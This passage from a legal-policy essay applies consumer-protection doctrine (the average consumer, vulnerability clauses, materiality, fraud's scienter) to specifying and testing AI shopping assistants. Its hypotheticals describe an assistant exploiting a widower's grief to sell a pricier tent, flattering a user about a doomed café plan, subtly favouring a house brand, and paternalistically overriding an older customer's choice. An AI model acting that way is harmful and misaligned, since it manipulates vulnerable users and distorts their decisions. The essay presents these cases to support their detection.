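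The Council of State's first question was whether the average consumer is *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory, or whether courts should also use the findings on bounded rationality. These show that people often decide without all the information they need, and that they choose differently when a seller presents the same options in a different way (the framing effect). The other questions were more practical:

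- Is it always aggressive to frame an offer so that an optional purchase looks compulsory?
- Can the authority require a seven-day gap?
- Does the EU's directive on insurance distribution prevent it from doing so?
- Does calling the combined offer aggressive unlawfully shift the burden of proof to the bank?

In a non-binding opinion before the Court ruled, Advocate General Emiliou argued that "reasonably" does not mean "perfectly". The average consumer may act rationally in one purchase but not in another, for instance when under emotional stress. He added that the EU would have had no reason to adopt the directive if consumers always acted rationally. He thought the burden of proof stayed with the authority, which had to show that the bank's practice was aggressive in its actual context.

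In *Sentenza della Corte (Quinta Sezione)* (2024), decided on 14 November, the Court of Justice examined the wording of recital 18 and avoided the term *homo economicus*. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary published five days later, explains the Court's reasoning. "Reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know, not to information specific to the transaction. "Reasonably observant and circumspect" leaves room for cognitive biases. The Court cited earlier rulings in which it accepted that people pay more attention to some goods than to others and may be unable to follow the details of a technical offer.

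However, a bias alone does not make a practice unfair. Somebody must establish that "in the particular circumstances of a specific situation" the practice would affect a reasonably attentive person enough to materially distort their behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect national courts to differ about when the evidence meets it.

The Court's remaining answers supported the AGCM only in part. The combined offer is not on the blacklist, and framing alone involves no pressure, so the offer is not automatically aggressive. It may still be misleading if it gives borrowers the impression that they cannot get the loan on its own, and the Court left the Italian judges to decide whether it does. According to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), an authority that has established an unfair practice may require a reasonable cooling-off period, unless an equally effective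 measure would interfere less with the trader's business. The insurance directive does not prevent this, but an authority cannot impose such a period on all traders as a precaution.

The ruling doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, but the seven-day gap suggests one possible test. If a bank offered the insurance immediately to some borrowers and a week later to others, and far fewer of the second group bought it, that would be decent evidence that the timing had affected borrowers' decisions. It wouldn't show which bias was responsible, or whether borrowers had just been in a hurry to get the money, but a court might not need to know that.

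### Real people or a yardstick

Behavioural critics object that the average consumer resembles few actual consumers. Cohen (2020) points out in *Bringing Down the Average* that people underestimate future risks and costs, make systematic errors and often shop in a hurry. If a court assumes a more careful consumer, sellers can profit from mistakes they could have predicted. The objection is stronger online, where companies can use data to identify and exploit the biases of individual customers, as Hinrichs and De Hert note. A company that has tried several versions of a page knows how its customers react to each, so it seems odd to excuse the most confusing version because a hypothetical customer would have read it more carefully.

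The best reply is that describing how people behave cannot determine how much protection they should have. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that judges should not treat the benchmark as an attempt to approximate real behaviour, even with the help of behavioural science or AI, because the legal question is normative. A survey may show that 15% of borrowers misread an offer, but not whether 15% is too many or whether the bank could fairly expect them to read the second page.

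The same commentary reports the criticism that behavioural research focuses on individual minds and neglects people's circumstances. In *Compass Banca*, the Court mentioned the borrower's need for money, the complexity of the contracts and the short time available. A borrower who urgently needs money may sign both contracts without making any cognitive error.

Another argument is consistency. A common benchmark is supposed to let courts across the EU judge traders on the same terms, and traders need some idea in advance of what they may say. If the standard simply followed consumers' behaviour, a statement could become unlawful because customers had grown more impatient since the seller wrote it.

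Both sides have a point. The defenders are right that data cannot choose the threshold, but that doesn't justify guessing at facts that somebody could measure. A judge who says that the typical borrower would have understood the offer is making a factual claim about borrowers, which may be wrong. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, thinks the judgment allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer by taking cognitive biases and other limitations into account. That would make the benchmark's factual assumptions more accurate, while the threshold would remain a normative choice.

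### Writing "reasonable" into a specification

The word "reasonable" is a problem for an AI developer because it covers both what customers know and what they ought to do. Suppose two testers disagree about whether the reply about the jacket would mislead a reasonable customer. They may disagree about whether most customers know that waterproof jackets can leak at the seams, which the developer can find out by asking customers. Or they may agree that most customers don't know this, but disagree about whether somebody planning a week in the Scottish rain ought to have asked, which a survey can't resolve. If the testers record only a yes or a no, the developer can't tell which disagreement they had, and the same problem arises with an AI judge asked the same question.

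It is better to ask the factual and normative questions separately. The factual question is what share of customers would form a particular false belief after reading the reply, compared with the share who would after reading a corrected version. The developer can test this in an experiment with people, or try to predict their answers, perhaps with a language model in their place. The normative question is what the assistant may expect of a customer, and the developer has to answer it in writing before testing begins.

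The case law helps somewhat with the second, because the distinction in *Compass Banca* between general knowledge and facts about the transaction works well for a shop. The assistant may assume customers know that a jacket will not keep their legs dry, but not that they know what the product sheet records about the seams.

In its 1983 letter, the FTC also asks how conspicuous a qualification is, how important the missing information is and whether the customer could find it elsewhere. If a product is cheap, easy to evaluate and frequently bought, the agency examines the case closely before bringing a complaint, because sellers of such goods depend on repeat customers. A developer could set stricter rules for products that don't meet these conditions, such as the jacket, whose buyer won't discover the problem with the seams until they are on a hillside.

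Once the developer has set a limit, the test needs enough readers to show whether a reply exceeds it. If three out of 20 people misunderstand a reply, the observed share is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. With 60 out of 400, it runs from roughly 12% to 19%. A small panel can therefore detect a reply that misleads most people, like the one about the jacket, but can't reliably detect one that misleads a significant minority.

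### One reader instead of a public

Both benchmarks assume that many people see the same message. When an advertisement misleads 15% of its audience, the readers differ but the text is the same. An AI shopping assistant writes a different reply each time, so a rate of 15% could mean that every reply would mislead a few customers, or that about one reply in seven would mislead nearly everybody. These faults need different fixes. To tell them apart, testers must show each of many replies to several readers, rather than asking each customer about the one reply they received.

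The assistant may also know a lot about the person it is talking to. Even when a seller targets a particular group, such as children, American and European law consider only how a reasonable or average member of that group would respond. *Who is the average consumer?* describes the EU test as an objective criterion, independent of what any specific consumer knows. This makes sense for a label on a packet, whose author will never meet the buyer, but less sense for a conversation.

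Suppose the assistant mentions the unsealed seams clearly enough for nearly everyone to understand, and the customer answers, "Great, so I can leave my spare fleece at home, since I won't get wet." The assistant's reply would pass the public test because a reasonable reader would have understood the warning, but the customer's answer shows that this reader did not. A specification could keep the reasonable customer as the minimum standard for every reply and add a separate rule that if the user's words reveal a false belief about something the assistant has told them, the assistant must correct it before continuing. A tester can check whether the assistant followed this rule from the transcript, without deciding what a reasonable person would have believed.

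## When the audience is vulnerable

The reasonable or average consumer poorly represents a seven-year-old watching a toy advertisement or a patient whose doctors have run out of treatments. A seller who misled only people like these could pass a test based on a typical adult. American, European and British laws therefore use a more susceptible consumer as the standard in some cases. They differ mainly in the conditions that must be met first.

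### Groups that a seller targets

In the United States, an audience's vulnerability usually becomes relevant because the seller has targeted that audience. The FTC then asks how a reasonable member of the audience would take the seller's claims. Examples in its 1983 letter include children, the elderly and the terminally ill, the last of whom might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. Whether another group counts depends on the facts of the claim.

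Older cases that the letter cites show how broadly this can apply. In a 1964 case about toys, the FTC adopted a finding that children are "unqualified by age or experience" to expect exaggeration. The complaint in *Travel King* (1975) alleged that the sellers had exploited the hopes of seriously ill people and their families to get them to travel for an "operation" that did not exist, and that some patients gave up conventional treatment as a result. In a 1977 case about a weight-loss product, the audience had no particular frailty, but the FTC observed that many people who want to lose weight hate dieting, so a promise of weight loss without it is hard for them to resist.

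The targeted-group test can also raise the level of knowledge assumed of the audience. The FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so a claim that would mislead patients may be acceptable in a medical journal. Similarly, an unexplained remark about a drug's side effects could be fine in an AI tool for hospital pharmacists but misleading in a public chatbot.

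This trigger doesn't cover a seller who hurts a susceptible group without aiming at it. The letter's summary is slightly wider than its main text because it also covers a practice that "affects" a particular group. The significant minority rule can also protect such a group, but only if enough people are misled and their reading is reasonable for the general public.

### Groups that a seller should have foreseen

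The UCPD has its own targeted-group test, and Article 5(3) adds a vulnerability clause that doesn't require targeting, so it can cover advertising aimed at everyone. The clause applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour of only a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this effect, a court judges the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group.

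The wording narrows the clause in three ways. "Only" limits it to practices that would leave other consumers unaffected. "Clearly identifiable" suggests a group that someone could describe in advance. The article lists its grounds without "such as", although recital 19 of the European Union's directive includes those words, which gives a lawyer some basis for arguing that the list is open. The clause also allows ordinary advertising exaggeration.

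The United Kingdom, which used to have the same three grounds, rewrote its clause in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Section 247, in force since 6 April 2025, keeps the foreseeability trigger but drops "only" and "clearly identifiable". Under it, people may be vulnerable because of their age, their physical or mental health, their credulity or "the circumstances they are in", among other things. Out-Law News (2024), a law firm's news service, describes this as an expansion of the earlier list.

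Guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), gives mourning, divorce and the loss of a job as examples of circumstances that can make someone vulnerable. Foreseeability is judged objectively, so the rules can still apply to a trader who never thought about the effect. The guidance also treats vulnerability as relative to the claim, so people may be vulnerable to one claim without being worse than others at judging unrelated ones. Wheelchair users may be vulnerable to advertising about easy access to a holiday resort, and people who care a lot about the environment may be more open to misleading green claims.

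### What the AI Act adds

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act differs in structure because it bans exploitation outright instead of adjusting a benchmark. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break it into four conditions. Somebody must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. There must also be a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the behaviour and the harm.

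Unlike the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) does not require the system to appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that the vulnerability has already reduced that ability.

The examples make the conditions easier to picture:

- **Age.** An AI toy gives a child digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another system targets older people with deceptive personalised offers.
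- **Disability.** A therapeutic chatbot exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.
- **Social or economic situation.** An algorithm aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in financial distress who live in low-income postcodes.

Under the guidelines, some practices that disadvantage vulnerable people don't count as exploiting them. An app that disabled people can't use is inaccessible, but it doesn't exploit their disability. A system that treats poor people worse because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them either, though its provider may be liable if it knows of unlawful discrimination and likely serious harm and does nothing. Targeting customers by phone model or travel habits is also not enough, even if these roughly track income.

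"Specific" refers to a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. It can include temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt, but not "grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person". That exclusion matters for companion chatbots, since loneliness is an obvious thing for them to exploit. The Commission would deal with such cases under Article 5(1)(a), if at all. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation BEUC produced with a Sciences Po law clinic, is based on tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It expresses doubt that Article 5 helps much with companions, because it is uncertain which practices the article bans.

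The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices do not bind courts. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines do bind the Commission when it applies the law itself, unless it can justify departing from them.

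### A trait or a state

The idea of digital vulnerability is that anyone can be made vulnerable online. A list of vulnerable groups works best if vulnerability is a trait only some people have. A salesman in a shop sees a customer for ten minutes, but a website can record when she hesitates, what she looks at late at night and which offers she accepted after a bad week, and change what it shows her accordingly. She may be a healthy, solvent 40-year-old who belongs to no protected group. Her situation makes her vulnerable, and the seller partly created it by knowing so much about her and controlling the screen.

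The CMA's *Consumer vulnerability* defines vulnerability as a situation in which a person may be unable to engage effectively in a market and so runs a particularly high risk of a poor deal. It says many people are vulnerable when they must choose between complex alternatives, and some become vulnerable after a bereavement, divorce or illness. The European Commission's guidelines describe a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions in order to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The guidelines call this manipulation, and the consumers in the example need not be old, disabled or poor.

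A good reply is that a clause covering everyone no longer distinguishes between cases. Article 5(3) replaces the average consumer with the average member of a vulnerable group. If every online shopper belongs to that group, its average member is just the average online shopper, and the replacement changes nothing. Legislators could lower the benchmark for everybody instead, but then they should say so and accept the extra warnings and forbidden sales talk that would follow. A developer would have the same trouble with the instruction "take special care with vulnerable users". If it applies to every conversation, a tester can't use it to identify the ones that need special care.

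This reply refutes the claim that everyone is always vulnerable, but it is weaker against the claim that anyone can be vulnerable for a while. Most people mourn eventually, but only a minority are mourning in any given month. The UK clause can still separate cases because its test is whether a group is *particularly* vulnerable to a practice, which requires a comparison with other consumers. However, the clause is harder to apply to temporary states. A date of birth is easy to check, while the only evidence of a temporary state is what the person said and what the seller recorded. With a chatbot, the transcript often contains that evidence.

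### A bereaved customer

Suppose a man tells the outdoor shop's AI assistant that his wife died three weeks ago. They had meant to walk the West Highland Way together, and now he wants to do it alone. He asks about a £900 expedition tent. The shop also sells a £250 tent, which it recommends for that route in its product notes. The assistant offers condolences, describes the expensive tent accurately and adds, "She would have wanted you to have the best." It does not mention the cheaper one.

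| Clause | Trigger | Does it cover him? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC targeted-group test | The seller directs the practice at a group | Arguably, since the assistant wrote the reply for a man it knew to be bereaved |
| UCPD Article 5(3) | The trader could foresee the effect on a group vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity | Doubtful, because grief is not on the list |
| UK section 247 | The trader could foresee that a group is particularly vulnerable, for reasons that include circumstances | Yes, very probably |
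| AI Act Article 5(1)(b) | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Probably not |

This reply went to one man and used what he had just said, which weakens any argument by the shop that its assistant serves walkers in general and targets nobody. *Travel King* also shows that the FTC has considered the hopes of distressed families before. Even if the FTC adopted the perspective of a reasonable newly bereaved person, it would still need a misleading message. It could find one here, because the reply suggests that the route calls for a £900 tent. If the assistant had mentioned the cheaper tent and then invoked his wife's memory, there might be no false impression left, and the deception test would hardly apply to the appeal to his grief.

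Under the UCPD, the shop could easily foresee the effect, but calling grief a "mental infirmity" stretches the term. Article 9(c) fits better. Under it, a court deciding whether a trader used undue influence must consider whether the trader exploited a "specific misfortune" that the trader was aware of and that was grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Whether a shop is aware of something a customer typed to its software at midnight is an open question that the 2005 text does not resolve.

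The UK clause is the easiest to apply, since the CMA's guidance names mourning and the man mentioned his loss. But the clause only changes the benchmark to the average person in mourning. The court would still have to decide whether the reply was likely to make that person take a different decision, such as buying the £900 tent.

The AI Act's clause probably does not apply, because the second condition is not met. The Commission's guidelines do not mention grief, but they exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it, and the same is true of grief. The clause might apply if his wife's death had left him deep in debt and the assistant exploited that. The price of a tent would also have to amount to significant harm, which seems unlikely for most buyers.

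A specification copied from the AI Act's list would therefore leave this man out, while one copied from the UK wording would include him.

### Protection and exploitation need the same inference

The man told the assistant about his wife. Another customer might write only, "We used to need a two-person tent, but I'll just need a single now." To treat this customer gently, the system has to guess what happened, and it could use the same guess to sell him the expensive tent by invoking his wife. A developer who builds a system that can respond gently to such hints therefore also builds most of the ability to exploit them.

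Forbidding an assistant to infer that a customer is vulnerable would be simple, but the legal tests create different incentives. Article 9(c) depends on the trader's awareness, so a shop might prefer an assistant that infers as little as possible. The UK clause depends on what the trader could reasonably have foreseen, so deliberate ignorance is a weak defence. The Commission's guidelines focus on openness and purpose instead. They allow a system to analyse customers' emotions to support them, provided the customers know about it. They also allow a bank to use a client's age or economic situation as an input, if it designed the system to protect vulnerable people and complies with the other relevant laws.

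A specification can avoid part of the problem by protecting everyone. If the assistant must always mention a suitable cheaper product, it doesn't need to know who is grieving. The case for digital vulnerability is most useful to a developer here, because a general safeguard also protects people whose state nobody detected. Some safeguards, such as suggesting a night's sleep before any large purchase, would be tiresome if the assistant applied them to everyone. For those, the developer could let the assistant use what a customer has said about their situation, but only to add information or remove pressure, and never to choose a more expensive product, raise a price or create urgency.

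Testers can check this with pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the customer mentions the death. If the assistant named the £250 tent in 90% of the ordinary conversations but only 60% of the bereaved ones, that would be good evidence that it uses grief to sell, whatever its developer intended. Testers should repeat the comparison with the hint about the single tent, because a system that passes when the customer is explicit may still react to the hint.

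They should also look for the opposite fault. An assistant that assumes every 75-year-old is confused, and keeps steering one away from the tent she has chosen, is also using a guess about her vulnerability to interfere with her decision.

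## Materiality: which false impressions matter

Under the materiality requirement, a false impression counts only if it is likely to affect a decision. Suppose the outdoor shop's assistant tells a customer that the jacket's manufacturer opened in 1974, when it opened in 1975. Everyone who reads the reply, vulnerable or not, now believes something false, but hardly anyone will buy or reject the jacket because of it, so the error is not material.

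Developers need a filter like this because an assistant that learned to treat all false impressions as equally bad would take as much care over founding dates as over leaking seams. Its replies would be longer and probably no more useful.

### What the FTC presumes and what it proves

The FTC often presumes that a claim or omission is material without requiring evidence, but the seller can try to rebut this presumption.

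The FTC presumes that express claims are material because, following a 1980 Supreme Court decision, it reasons that businesses don't usually pay to advertise things nobody cares about. This reasoning is weaker for implied claims, since a seller may not have noticed the implication, so the FTC takes special care with those. It still infers materiality if evidence shows that the seller intended the implied claim. For example, the company behind the painkiller Anacin had tried to distinguish it from aspirin. The FTC concluded that buyers would care what Anacin actually contained, because otherwise the company had no reason to make the distinction. The FTC also presumes materiality if the seller knew, or should have known, that a claim was false or that an ordinary consumer needed the omitted information to evaluate the product.

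The FTC also presumes that claims are material if they significantly involve health or safety. Depending on the facts, it presumes the same of information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, efficacy or cost. In one case, advertisements claimed that only Fedders air conditioners were sure to cool a room on extra hot, humid days, and cooling is the reason people buy an air conditioner. In another, a remedy for tiredness worked only for the small minority whose tiredness came from a lack of iron. In a third, a seller did not adequately disclose how many assignments its courses involved, although students paid according to the number they handed in. Information about durability, performance, warranties or quality is also likely to be material.

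If none of this settles the question, the agency may require evidence that consumers care. A higher price can be evidence, because people who pay more for a product with an advertised feature than for a similar product without it presumably value the feature. A reliable survey or credible testimony is also enough.

Several of these presumptions would apply to the reply about the jacket. Keeping rain out is the purpose of a waterproof jacket, and the shop had the product sheet, so it should have known that a customer planning for a wet week would need to hear about the seams.

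The presumption that express claims are material is harder to apply to a chatbot. An advertiser chooses a few words and pays to publish them, while an assistant easily produces hundreds and may mention the founding date only because it is wordy. The mere presence of a claim in its answer is therefore poor evidence that anyone cares about it. The customer's question is better evidence. She asked whether the jacket would keep her dry, so a false impression about rain is very likely to matter to her. The FTC also cites a definition from the American Law Institute, a body that publishes summaries of American law, under which a fact can be material because the speaker knows that this particular listener is likely to consider it important. This definition suits conversations well. If a customer mentions that she avoids animal products, a false statement about the lining is material for her even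 if most buyers would ignore it.

### Why materiality and injury are one concept

In its 1983 letter, the FTC describes injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept". A deceived consumer is injured if she would have chosen differently had she known the truth, and a claim is material if such different choices are likely. Showing that a claim is material therefore also shows that injury is likely, and the agency does not have to prove a financial loss as well.

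This makes sense only if losing the choice you would have made is itself an injury, and the agency treats it as one. It doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified. If a customer wants a jacket sewn in Scotland and the assistant wrongly tells her that this one was, it is no defence that the jacket is just as good. Conversely, a real difference between two products is immaterial if it is unlikely to affect anyone's choice. A refund doesn't remove the injury. In a case against Sears, the FTC pointed out that returning a large item and finding a replacement takes considerable time and expense. Competitors suffer too, because they lose customers who would have preferred their product.

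The approach is weak because it takes little account of how serious the injury is. A false claim that sells a £3 tent peg and one that leads a patient to give up treatment can both be material. Agencies can allow for the difference when they decide which cases to bring, but a developer who copies only the definition into a specification will omit that distinction.

### The decision to enter a shop

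Under the UCPD's materiality filter, a practice counts as misleading only if it is likely to change a transactional decision. Such decisions can include disposing of a product or deciding to do nothing.

The Court of Justice case *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013) arose from an Italian supermarket promotion. In March 2008 a leaflet for COOP Italia stores advertised reductions of up to 50%, including on a laptop. A customer went to the supermarket in Trento during the offer, found that the laptop was not available and complained. The Italian competition authority fined the two companies responsible. They appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether false or deceptive information was enough by itself to make a practice misleading, or whether it also had to be likely to affect a consumer's decision.

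The doubt arose because the Italian and German texts of Article 6 seemed to allow the first reading, while the English and French texts pointed to the second. The Court of Justice chose the second because misleading practices are one kind of unfair practice, and every unfair practice must be capable of distorting the consumer's economic behaviour.

But the Court defined "transactional decision" broadly, to include any decision directly related to the decision whether to buy, "in particular the decision to enter the shop". The man in Trento could not have bought the laptop, but the leaflet may still have caused him to make a transactional decision by entering the shop. By the same reasoning, a customer who follows an assistant's link to a product page because of a false statement has probably made one too, whether or not she buys anything. This definition also makes the effect of a false statement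 easier to observe, since far more people follow links than buy.

### What investors would want to know

American securities law also has a materiality requirement, and courts there have been more explicit about how much a fact must matter. The U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) arose after National Industries bought 34% of TSC and placed five of its nominees on TSC's board. TSC then proposed to sell all its assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint document recommending the deal. A shareholder complained that the document left out important facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

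The court of appeals had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this bar was too low because managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must be one that would have had actual significance in the shareholder's deliberations or, as the Court also put it, would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information, but nobody has to prove that it would have changed the vote.

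Twelve years later, in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to an uncertain event. Basic's managers had been discussing a merger since September 1976, but Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued.

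The trial court thought the merger talks were not material, because a merger was not reasonably certain at the time of the denials. The court of appeals thought the denials themselves made the talks material. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both views and held that materiality depends on a balance between the probability that an event will happen and its magnitude if it does. A merger can end a small company's existence, so talks about one can matter at an early stage, even though most such talks fail. But denying something trivial does not make it material. The FTC, by contrast, presumes that an express claim in an advertisement is material until somebody shows otherwise.

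Lawyers often summarise the test as probability times magnitude, and a developer could use it to rank omissions. If a zip and a camping stove each have a 1 in 50 chance of failing, the assistant can probably omit the zip's risk but should mention the stove's, because a gas leak in a tent can kill. But the Court did not treat the test as a calculation. It rejected a proposed bright-line test because, although easy to apply, it was bound to include too much or too little, and it quoted an advisory committee's view that nobody can translate materiality into a numerical formula.

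### Measuring a shift in choices

A developer who has to check thousands of replies may want a formula anyway. The one below is only an illustration, and no court or agency uses it. It compares the probability of a choice under the false impression with its probability under the truth:

shift = P(choice | false impression) − P(choice | truth)

The false impression counts as material if the size of the shift reaches a threshold that the developer has set beforehand.

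Suppose 34 of every 100 customers buy the jacket after reading the original reply, and 30 of every 100 buy it after reading a version that mentions the unsealed seams. The shift is 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04, or four percentage points. Whether that is material depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Result for the jacket | Material? |
|---|---|---|
| A shift of at least 5 points | 4 points | No |
| A shift of at least 3 points | 4 points | Yes |
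| At least 10% more purchases than under the truth | 34 instead of 30, or about 13% more | Yes |
| At least 1,000 additional purchases, over 1,000 conversations | 40 | No |
| At least 1,000 additional purchases, over 10 million conversations | 400,000 | Yes |

The case law doesn't supply the number. Preston and Richards found figures of 9%, 14% and 15% in older FTC cases, but these are shares of people who took, or were likely to take, a false meaning from an advertisement, and many of them may have bought nothing. The share of people misled can be very different from the share who buy as a result. For every 100 customers, the reply about the jacket could easily leave 50 more with a false belief and sell only four more jackets.

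The European wording could suggest that four points is nowhere near enough. If the false impression put nobody off, 96 customers in 100 did what they would have done anyway, so a court might conclude that the typical customer was unaffected. A developer shouldn't rely on that reading, because few advertisements change most readers' minds and the ban would hardly ever apply to a purchase. The test in *TSC*, by contrast, doesn't require a changed decision at all. If 80 customers in 100 said that they had wanted to know about the seams, the omission could easily be material under that test, even if it shifted purchases by only four points or not at all.

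The last two rows of the table contain the same reply and the same shift. A leaking jacket is just as bad for the customer who bought it if the shop is small, which is a good reason to judge the reply by its rate. But rewriting the reply takes about the same effort whether 1,000 people will read it or 10 million, so a developer with a very large audience has much less excuse for leaving a four-point shift uncorrected. Such a developer could reasonably set a lower threshold or use the count to decide what to fix first.

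Small shifts are also hard to detect. With 100 customers in each group, a result of 34 against 30 could easily arise by chance. The developer would need about 2,100 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

Even an exact measurement of purchases can miss changed decisions. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells customers that the jacket is bright orange. Some buy it for that reason and just as many decide against it, so total purchases don't change even though many people chose differently. Comparing customers who like bright colours with those who don't would reveal some of these changed decisions.

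The 30 customers in 100 who would buy the jacket anyway might also buy sealant or pack a second set of dry clothes if they knew about the seams. The FTC recognises that material information can affect conduct other than the decision to purchase. Its example is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which mattered to people who already owned the car.

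### Conversations without a purchase

The filter was designed for sales and gives odd results elsewhere. Suppose a tenant asks a general-purpose chatbot about her rights, and it wrongly tells her that her landlord can evict her without notice. She moves out that weekend. This is a much bigger decision than buying a jacket, but she has bought nothing from the chatbot's provider and may not even pay for the service. A lawyer could argue that the answer was a service she relied on, or that the error affected whether she kept her subscription. Either argument might succeed, but the error matters because it led her to leave her home, which neither argument addresses.

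Flattery is harder to assess. A chatbot tells a man that his plan for a climbing café is outstanding, although its own calculations show that he can't afford the rent. He is delighted and renews his subscription. Renewal is a transactional decision, so that part of the European test is easy to meet. But Article 6 also requires the deception to concern certain elements of the transaction, such as the main characteristics of the product, whereas his false belief is about his café. The best answer is probably that he is paying for an honest assessment, so false praise misleads him about the quality of what he is buying. If he signs a lease instead, the harm is greater but less connected to the sale of the subscription. If he only feels pleased, no decision has changed, so the flattery isn't material.

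Distortions that are too small to matter individually can matter together. Suppose 20 slightly slanted remarks in a long conversation each raise the chance of a purchase by half a percentage point. None reaches a three-point threshold, but together they could raise the chance by ten points if their effects add up. A developer who tested each sentence separately would miss this, so the test should cover the whole conversation. The FTC already considers the entire "course of dealing" when it decides how consumers are likely to respond.

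That remedy doesn't help when the distortion is spread over many purchases. Suppose each recommendation an assistant makes raises the chance that a customer buys the shop's own brand by half a percentage point. A customer who follows its advice on 200 purchases a year will, on average, make one of them differently. No single conversation contains a material shift, and she would never notice. The developer can find the bias only by adding up the assistant's recommendations across products and customers, because no particular reply is at fault.

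### Should any decision count?

The obvious change is to drop "transactional" and count any decision. Some legal definitions already come close. The American Law Institute's definition covers whatever a reasonable person would regard as important in deciding how to act, and its commentary includes "sentimental considerations" as well as money. The AI Act's ban on materially distorting behaviour does not require a transaction either. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) describes the UCPD itself as a safety net that urgently needs reworking, and lists addictive design and AI-enabled manipulation among the unfair practices that have emerged since 2005. Addictive design may take up many of a user's evenings without the user spending any money.

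The strongest point in favour is that the reason for the filter has little to do with payment. If the injury is making a choice you would not have made had you known the truth, the tenant who left her home was injured at least as much as the customer with the wet jacket.

The main objection is that a filter which counts every decision removes very little, because almost any belief affects some decision, even if only about what to say in conversation. A developer would be back to policing trivial errors, such as wrong founding dates, and the assistant might respond by giving users too much trivial information, which was the Court's worry in *TSC*. Evidence would also be harder to get, since a shop can count its sales but a chatbot's operator doesn't know how many tenants moved out. And the further a requirement moves from purchases, the less the decided cases help in applying it.

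These objections are good reasons not to count every decision, but they don't justify counting only purchases. A developer could list additional decisions that count, such as those about medical treatment, physical safety, legal rights, housing, employment and voting, and presume that a false impression is material if it bears on one of them. This copies the FTC's method of presuming materiality by subject, so a tester would not have to find out what the tenant did. For decisions not on the list, the tester would need some evidence that the false impression mattered, which the user's own question will often provide.

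A list would still leave out the man who only felt pleased about his café. He has made no decision, so a broader definition of "decision" wouldn't cover him either. If a developer thinks an assistant should not flatter people, or misinform those who ask only out of interest, the developer needs a separate accuracy requirement that applies whether or not anyone acts on the answer.

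## State of mind: consumer deception without intent, fraud with it

An assistant that wrongly tells a customer a jacket is waterproof does her the same harm whether it meant to mislead her or made an honest mistake. Consumer authorities can usually treat the two cases alike, because they look at the message and its likely effect. In a fraud case the difference is usually decisive, because the person suing has to prove scienter, the guilty state of mind.

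### What a fraud case requires

The elements of fraud vary somewhat between courts. The Supreme Court of Canada gave a fairly typical list in a 2014 ruling, which the UBC Wiki reproduces:

- The defendant made a false representation.
- The defendant knew that it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.
- The representation caused the other person to act.
- That person suffered a loss as a result.

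For fraud, American courts commonly also require that the defendant intended the other person to rely on the statement and that relying on it was reasonable. The FTC has to prove much less in a deception case, where it does not have to show a guilty mind, an actual victim or financial loss.

*Fraud and Other Misrepresentation*, an American legal commentary, divides scienter into two parts. The defendant must know that the statement is false or recklessly disregard whether it is true, and must intend someone to rely on it. A person is reckless in this sense if they make a statement knowing that they don't know enough to be confident in it. The second part doesn't separate honest sellers from dishonest ones, because both want customers to rely on what they say.

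Some courts have gone further and required an intent to deceive. Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation* includes a Nebraska ruling in which the judges found that their own past decisions disagreed on this point. Suppose a salesman assures a customer that a jacket's seams are sealed, hoping he is right but never having looked at them. He is reckless but may not intend to deceive her, so the result could depend on which Nebraska decisions a court followed.

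### The auditors and the unopened mail

For more than 20 years, Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, persuaded customers to put money into "escrow" accounts that would supposedly earn a high return. The accounts did not exist, and Nay kept the money. The fraud came to light in 1968, when he killed himself and left a note describing the accounts as "spurious". His customers sued Ernst & Ernst, the accounting firm that had audited the brokerage since 1946.

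Nay had forbidden anyone else to open mail addressed to him, even when he was away. The customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered this rule, and that investigating the rule would have uncovered the fraud. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" and expressly said they were not alleging intentional fraud. An appeals court let the case proceed because auditors who failed in a duty to inquire could be liable for a fraud that the inquiry would have uncovered.

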